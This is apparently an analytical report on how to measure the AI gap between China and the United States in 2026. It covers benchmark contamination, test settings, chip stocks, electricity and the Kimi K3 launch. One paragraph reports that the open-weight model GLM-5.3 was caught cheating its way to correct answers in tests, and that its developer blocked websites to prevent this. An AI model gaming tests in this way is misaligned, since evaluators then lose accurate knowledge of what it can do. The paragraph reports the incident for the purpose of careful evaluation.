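The choice of tests also affects comparisons between CAISI's own reports. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro took eight of the same tests and scored within about two points of each other on all but the hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent against 32. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Some of that difference may be a real gain in hacking. But CAISI also changed its list of tests between May and July, dropping ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro did badly, and adding ExploitBench.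 The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

Epoch AI, which has the longest record, found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. EconoTimes cites a much shorter lag on another measure, the Progress Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match one American closed model, which may not have been the best one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months because of American export controls, China's immature chip industry and the crackdown on distillation.

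| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 93 days |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (hacking only), June 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (all areas), June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
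| Ahmed | Chinese models in future | up to 9 months |

The shortest lag in the table comes from tests the developer chose itself. Broad measures by outsiders mostly give a lag of six to eight months, which is probably the best single estimate for 2026. But a new release from either side can change that estimate by several months at once.

### Public tests and held-out tests

Most benchmarks are public, which is one likely reason for DeepSeek's flattering results. Developers collect training text from web pages, code repositories and academic papers, and benchmark questions and answers end up in all of these. A model that saw an answer in training may remember it instead of working it out. If a model has memorised a fifth of a test and can solve 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 68 per cent. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident. A developer can also train heavily on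 problems that closely resemble a famous test, which raises the score more than it raises the model's skill.

A held-out benchmark avoids this because nobody has published its questions. CAISI used two in its evaluation of V4 Pro. One was PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps "semi-private", which means a few outside parties may have seen them. The table shows CAISI's scores as percentages.

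| Test | Area | Public? | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
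| PortBench | Software | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Partly | 46 | 63 | 79 |

On the first six tests, V4 Pro averages about 88 and Opus 4.6 about 87. On the last three, V4 Pro averages 41 and Opus 4.6 averages 56. DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6 was therefore true for the kind of test in the first six rows.

Contamination fits this pattern but doesn't fully explain it, because the hacking challenges are public and V4 Pro did badly on them too. (CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks.) The three tests at the bottom are also the ones with the most room for improvement. The mathematics tests are close to saturated, meaning that every strong model gets nearly everything right, so two countries can get similar scores even if one is ahead. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so one mistake lowers the score by more than three points. In July, GLM-5.2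 even scored higher on SMT 2025 than Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model (97.8 against 95.0).

The two software tests help separate these explanations. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on PortBench. Converting the scores to odds removes much of the effect of saturation, but the gap is still larger on PortBench, where Opus 4.6's odds were 1.9 times V4 Pro's, compared with 1.3 times on the public test. Contamination or narrow training would produce this pattern, but PortBench also involves a different kind of work, and one pair of tests can't settle the matter.

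Held-out tests also have a weakness, which could favor American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so DeepSeek and Z.ai never saw the questions. It reached the American models through online services, so the questions passed through computers it didn't control. There is no evidence that anyone has trained on the questions. But they will stay secret from Chinese developers for longer than from American ones, so CAISI needs to keep writing new questions.

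### Settings that change the score

Two honest testers can get different scores from the same model. In early July, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, its joint assessment with UK AISI put the score at 24.4 per cent. The difference is probably too large to be chance alone, which suggests that a difference in set-up affected the score.

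Prompts can have a larger effect. Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics questions that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used it and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. On a saturated test, that difference would be enough to make a model that otherwise looks level with the leaders look well behind.

The testers must also decide how long a model may work. CAISI sets a budget in weighted tokens: output tokens count in full, new input tokens at 23 per cent, and all input, including the rereading of earlier steps, at 2 per cent. Suppose a model on a software task writes 100,000 tokens, reads 1 million new ones, and takes in 20 million in total as it rereads earlier steps. It has used 100,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 730,000 weighted tokens, which fits within the budget of 1 million for PortBench but not the 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.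 CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons of this kind. A budget in dollars would give different results and favour cheap models.

Developers can also count attempts generously. In its own ExploitBench run for *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai ran each task three times and credited the model with every capability it reached in any attempt. A model that reaches some capability in 30 per cent of attempts will reach it at least once in three attempts about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). This is a legitimate way to measure what a persistent attacker could do, but the result is not comparable with an average over single attempts.

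A correct answer doesn't always show skill. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular caught the model cheating in its tests. Z.ai seems to know the risk, because it blocked all but a few essential websites during its ExploitBench run to stop the model from cheating. Testers who only count correct answers will miss cheating, so someone has to read what the model did.

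Safeguards matter most in the hacking tests. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters off, as it did in the Kimi K3 assessment, but left in place the refusals each developer had trained into its model. This is the right choice for comparing what two countries can build, since an American agency could presumably get the same access. But a criminal who uses the public American services faces the filters, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 runs it without them and can also remove its trained refusals. The American lead in these tests therefore overstates the difference in what ordinary attackers can use.

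Unreleased models affect the comparison in the opposite direction. CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag compares publicly released models from each country. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users, scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. In the same report, the best public American model scored 40.7 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, so GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by nearly twice as much as it trailed the public model. Chinese developers may also be holding back models that outsiders can't test.

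### Can a government judge its rival's models fairly?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the department wanted that result.

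Officials don't always want China to look weak, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which argued in November for measures against Chinese models, found that "near-frontier performance" is helping to drive their adoption in the United States. It also attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Officials can describe the same gap of six to eight months as American dominance or as a Chinese threat, depending on which policy they want to promote, so the test scores are safer to rely on than the statements that accompany them.

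The harder objection is that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, a private test, for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models. The two tests with unpublished questions also made up about three tenths of the total. ARC-AGI-2 counted for a fifth because it was the only test of abstract reasoning that V4 Pro took, and PortBench counted for about a tenth.

CAISI has given two main answers to the charge of bias. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't look at the results and then choose the tests on which V4 Pro did worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, and later Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest. An evaluator could easily make an open-weight model look bad by setting it up carelessly, and these matching scores mostly rule that out. Neither answer shows that the benchmarks were a fair selection, and fixing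 a list in advance protects against less if the list changes from one report to the next.

CAISI has also published results unfavorable to its own country's models. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but by May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

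The strongest support for the main finding comes from evidence that doesn't rely on CAISI's private tests. Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government, finds an average lag of seven months, close to CAISI's estimates. Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 on the Japanese finance exams also supports the finding. Outsiders can repeat much of CAISI's work by downloading V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and running the public benchmarks on them, but they can't repeat the PortBench tests. CAISI could fix this by publishing each year's questions after replacing them, which would let critics check the old scores without spoiling the new test.

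## Which indicators describe a nation's AI capability as a whole?

CAISI's tests compare one model with another, but a country can have an excellent model and little capacity to run it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it was short of computing power. A country can also be strong without having a leader. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier, with China, where dozens of companies release competitive models. China could lose one or two of these companies and stay near the frontier.

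A national assessment therefore needs figures on chips, electricity, researchers and AI use as well as test scores. Epoch AI publishes most of the chip figures and updates them several times a year. Stanford HAI (2026) publishes the AI Index annually. The International Energy Agency (IEA) covers electricity. MacroPolo, a think tank, counted leading researchers in 2019 and 2022. The Pew Research Center surveys Americans, and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government body, reports on internet use about twice a year.

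Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of NVIDIA's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

| Indicator | United States | China | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% of the world's | About 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| AI chip output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 23 million (NVIDIA) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
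| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | 45% of the world's | 25% | IEA, 2025 |
| AI revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic = 100 | Six leading companies = about 10 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Where top AI researchers worked, 2022 | 42% | 28% | MacroPolo |
| People using generative AI, 2025 | 34% of adults had tried ChatGPT | 36.5% of the population | Pew, CNNIC |
| Best score on PostTrainBench, a test of AI research skill | 41.4 | 36.6 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 |

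### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI uses chip makers' sales, customs records and press reports to estimate who has AI chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip as Chinese if a Chinese company bought it. It leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, even when a Chinese developer uses them.

Smuggling is large enough to change estimates of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the estimate combines evidence from indictments and press investigations with a guess at how much smuggling went undetected. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips came to roughly 1.2 million, so the total could be between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Trade statistics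 also support the conclusion that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops by June 2025 and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 by the end of that year. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, here in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so the two totals equal roughly 800,000 and 1.05 million H100s. The second is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 million, which excludes smuggled chips. This is reassuring because the two estimates come from different kinds of data.

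Totals in exaflops are easy to inflate because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 1 petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop) in 8-bit arithmetic and 2 in 4-bit. An official could double the reported total by switching from 8-bit to 4-bit figures, with no new chips.

Shares of world computing power can also mislead. In May 2025 Epoch AI put China at 15 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, and in October 2026 it put China at about 10 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022. The first figure covers known clusters and the second covers chip deliveries, so the difference doesn't mean that China's share fell by a third. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because information about China's computing infrastructure is patchy.

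The gap between individual companies is even wider than the gap between countries. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as the central estimate for all of China (about 1.9 million). If ten Chinese developers had split the national stock equally, each would have had about a ninth as much as OpenAI. Their real shares would be smaller, because much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the top laboratories, for tasks such as recommending videos and advertisements.

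### Domestic chip output

A country that buys its chips can lose access to them, so analysts also look at the chips it makes itself. Counting those chips is as misleading as counting parameters. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million it expects from NVIDIA. But NVIDIA's average chip is six to seven times as fast, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total.

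Even that comparison probably overstates Huawei's performance, because its software is less mature and developers get a smaller share of the chips' peak speed in practice. Huawei's main strength is connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, compared with 72 in NVIDIA's standard rack, which makes up for some of the weakness of each chip.

About a third of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, 430,000 chips use the remaining stockpile of South Korean memory plus some that smugglers brought in during 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

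American output isn't wholly domestic either. NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the world's leading AI chips. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

Changes in export policy can alter a nation's computing power faster than building chip factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing for keeping export controls, estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Analysts should therefore report purchased and domestically made chips separately.

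### Electricity

China's electricity supply helps it in AI only if it has chips to use the power. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and people often cite this as its great advantage in AI. But American data centres used nearly twice as much electricity as Chinese ones in 2024, according to the IEA. Those data-centre totals don't separate AI from ordinary computing.

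A given amount of electricity also produces less computing in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and about 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts for each. Horinger therefore needs roughly twice as much power for the same nominal speed, which cheap electricity can offset, though it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

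Data centre counts are no better, because they ignore size. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Horinger and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee each count as one, although Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Power is a useful indicator because governments and companies can't easily hide it. Epoch AI estimated the Horinger site's growth from satellite images, taking blurred fan blades on the cooling towers and parked cars as signs that buildings were running. It put the site at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Satellite images can't identify the chips, so that part of the estimate relies on Huawei's disclosures and on which chips were available.

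### Capacity to serve users

Kimi K3 stores its 2.8 trillion parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the model. Moonshot recommends running it on connected systems of 64 or more chips, so few organisations can run K3 well, even though anyone can download it.

How many people a country can serve depends mostly on what they do with the model. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 208 billion operations. Suppose a chip equal to an H100 reaches 10 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed. It can then process about 82 million tokens a day. Huawei's entire 2026 output, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, could support:

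- about 3.6 billion people who each use 20,000 tokens a day in ordinary chat, or
- about 7 million programmers whose software agents each get through 10 million tokens a day.

These figures are rough, and the 10 per cent is an assumption. Agents could do considerably more with the same budget by reusing earlier work. But the figures show why China can have hundreds of millions of chatbot users and still be short of chips for the most valuable uses.

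No government publishes its country's serving capacity, so analysts have to use substitutes such as revenue and traffic on model marketplaces. The six leading Chinese companies together earn a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, but this understates how much their models are used, because Chinese developers charge less and earn nothing when somebody runs a downloaded model. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of all tokens on one marketplace, OpenRouter, within a year. However, a developer can raise its share by cutting prices or giving tokens away, and OpenRouter's customers aren't a representative sample of any country.

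In November 2026, Epoch AI began publishing an index of chips' capacity to run models. The index accounts for memory and connections as well as arithmetic speed, so it should give a better picture than H100-equivalents, which ignore memory and connections.

### Developers, researchers and borrowed skill

The number of developers near the frontier depends on where the cutoff is set. Gul's list of Chinese model makers includes Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June. A wide field makes surprises more likely, as Gul argues. But it also divides a small stock of chips among many teams, and developers that learn from the same foreign model aren't independent sources of skill.

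Figures on researchers can be used to argue that either China or the United States is ahead. MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but more of them worked in the United States than in China. The share working in the United States had fallen from 59 per cent in 2019, while the share working in China had risen from 11 per cent. The figures are now four years old, and they leave out people at companies that have stopped publishing their best work.

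Nobody publishes a figure for how much a country's models depend on the outputs of foreign models, and accusations of distillation are not a substitute for one.

The use of AI in AI research is nearly as hard to measure. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent a small pretrained model to improve, and the scores in the table come from Moonshot's own runs. These scores measure whether a model can do such work, not how much of it a laboratory delegates to AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's launch statement, also reports that an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation (rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips) late in development. Outsiders can't check this, and a company may exaggerate such claims to impress customers or play them down to avoid regulation.

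### Does the frontier decide, or the spread?

How much weight each indicator deserves depends on why being ahead in AI matters. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who co-wrote the survey of Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, gives one answer in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

Ding argues that technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power by raising productivity across the economy. This takes decades, because each industry has to reorganise around the technology. The country that spreads it most widely therefore gains most. Spreading it requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States, where machine tools spread further and colleges trained many more mechanical engineers, became the leading economic power. A century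 later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding has also argued that China does much worse on measures of adoption than on measures of invention.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the opposite view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argues that AI, unlike electricity, can help to build better AI, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress into a year or less, and that the first country to do this would have a decisive military advantage before its rival's economy had time to adapt.

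Part of this disagreement is factual. If leading models sped up their developers' research enough, the gap between the leader and the rest should widen. Epoch AI's record of China's lag since 2023 shows no steady widening so far. That is weak evidence against Amodei and Aschenbrenner, because they were writing about more capable systems than most of those in the data.

The right indicator also depends on the purpose of the assessment. An official worried about cyberattacks should care about the best model, because a few skilled operators with one copy of it can do great harm. An official interested in economic growth should care more about use. Open-weight models also let a country benefit from AI without leading in it. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that the American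 delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for lighter ones. By Ding's reasoning, this use of a Chinese model helps the American economy.

Measures of use also have problems. The nearly equal percentages for the two countries in the table are not directly comparable, because Pew asked adults whether they had ever used one American product, while CNNIC counted users of any generative AI among people of all ages. Neither figure shows whether people use AI for work or for fun. China's State Council has set a target for AI applications to reach over 70 per cent penetration by 2027, which gives local officials a reason to overcount.

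A nation's stock of AI computing power is the best single indicator of its overall AI capability, because laboratories need chips for research and everyone else needs them to use the results.

### Misreadings in 2021 and 2025

In 2021 observers overrated China's AI capability because of the size of its models, especially WuDao 2.0. The Chinese search company Baidu also had a model with 260 billion parameters by the end of that year. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything comparable ready. Baidu presented its competing chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 with recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell by as much as 10 per cent that day.

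In the United States, the overestimate affected the debate on regulation, because opponents could say that any rules would give China the lead. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered them in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), which put Chinese language models two or three years behind.

That correction was reasonable at the time but soon went out of date. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, still put America two or three years ahead, partly because of China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than its American rivals but had learned to do more with each one, so many people were wrong to conclude that it couldn't compete.

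DeepSeek published V3's scores and cost in December 2024. Investors had all the figures they needed but didn't take them seriously, and they reacted only after R1 appeared a month later. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned it from official devices.

Some investors mistakenly took DeepSeek's low costs as proof that chips no longer mattered. American technology shares recovered once OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments of many billions of dollars. DeepSeek's efficiency was real, but American companies could use the same methods on many more chips.

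### Did trillion-parameter announcements move markets or policy?

Share prices fell sharply after Kimi K3 was released on a Thursday. By the end of Friday 17 July, the main indexes in South Korea and Taiwan had lost more than 6 per cent and Japan's had lost 4, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). An American index of chip companies lost about 10 per cent that week. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes the analyst Tony Sycamore as saying that estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's value had fallen by $314 billion. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip maker, rose by up to 5.4 per cent the following Monday.

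K3 probably caused some of this, but not all. Chip shares had already been volatile, and the weekly figure includes three days of trading before the release. The $314 billion is also a change in estimates for two companies that had no share price.

Investors seem to have reacted more to price and performance than to size. The reports attribute the July 2026 fall to fear that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive chips, and they compare it with the fall in January 2025. R1 had less than a quarter of K3's parameters, yet NVIDIA's shares fell about 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, compared with just over 2 per cent before trading opened on 17 July 2026.

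The publicity mentioned model size. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) put it in the headline, and *Chinese Startup Moonshot's Kimi K3 AI Model Halts New Subscription* (2026) called parameters "a measurement of an AI model's capabilities".

K3 added to a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. Officials talked about distillation, security and sanctions, and none of their arguments depended on K3's parameter count.

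### Reading the Kimi K3 announcement

An analyst keeping running estimates of both K3's ability and China's overall strength after 16 July 2026 would start the K3 estimate from Epoch AI's average lag of seven months.

| When | What the analyst could learn | Effect on the estimate of K3 | Effect on the estimate of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 2.8 trillion total parameters | Slight | Almost none |
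| Day one | Moonshot's own scores, and its admission that K3 trails two American models | Moderate | Slight |
| One week | Third place on Artificial Analysis's index | Large | Moderate |
| One week | British and American hacking tests | Large, for security only | Moderate, for security only |
| One week | Pause in new subscriptions | None | Slight |
| One week | Fall in share prices | None | None |
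| Three months | Published weights and model card | Moderate | Slight |
| Three months | An improved model of the same size | None | Moderate |

On the day K3 was released, even its size was uncertain, with Fortune (2026) reporting 2.7 trillion parameters instead of 2.8 trillion. The difference is more than half the size of GPT-3, but it hardly matters. Li's curve predicts that K3 would score only about 7 points higher on obscure facts than Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot also disclosed that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Multiplying that share by 2.8 trillion gives 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure, because the model also has components that every token uses.

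Moonshot's scores were more informative but needed adjusting downward. In its launch table, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on six of eight coding tests, but one of the six was Moonshot's own test and Moonshot ran two others in a modified setting. K3 also beat GPT-5.5, which was about three months old, on nearly everything. DeepSeek had claimed that V4 Pro lagged by two months, but CAISI then measured a lag of eight. Moonshot's admission that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol deserved more trust, since the company had no reason to understate its own model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned the same day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability. A sensible estimate that evening would have been a lag of four to seven months.

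By 23 July, an outside ranking had confirmed that K3 was close to the leading models overall, but the British and American institutes had found it far behind them at hacking. An analyst should have kept these findings separate instead of averaging them.

The pause in subscriptions was more informative about capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot promised to dedicate all available computing resources to existing subscribers. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links the shortage to China's wider difficulties with chips. That fits the national figures, but a start-up in any country could run out of capacity after an unexpected success, and American companies have paused sign-ups too. Alibaba, with its large cloud business, might have coped better. The pause should therefore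 have shifted the estimate of China's capacity only slightly.

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Outsiders could then check the model's size and run their own tests, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters. The published comparisons also changed. Claude Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench, a programming test, rose from 84.6 in the launch table to 88.0 in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, so K3's lead fell from 3.7 points to 0.3. The licence also needed checking, because Lv calls it a modified version of the permissive MIT licence while the model card names a separate Kimi K3 License, and the terms affect how widely companies abroad can use the model.

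The active count also allows a rough estimate of the size of the training run. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, 10,000 H800 chips could do that in about nine weeks. Those chips would be around half a per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a country could build a model like K3 and still be very short of chips for everything else.

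In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters as the original model, 2.8 trillion, but scores higher. The higher scores were more useful for estimating China's AI capability than the parameter count, because they were evidence that Moonshot could keep improving a model after launch.
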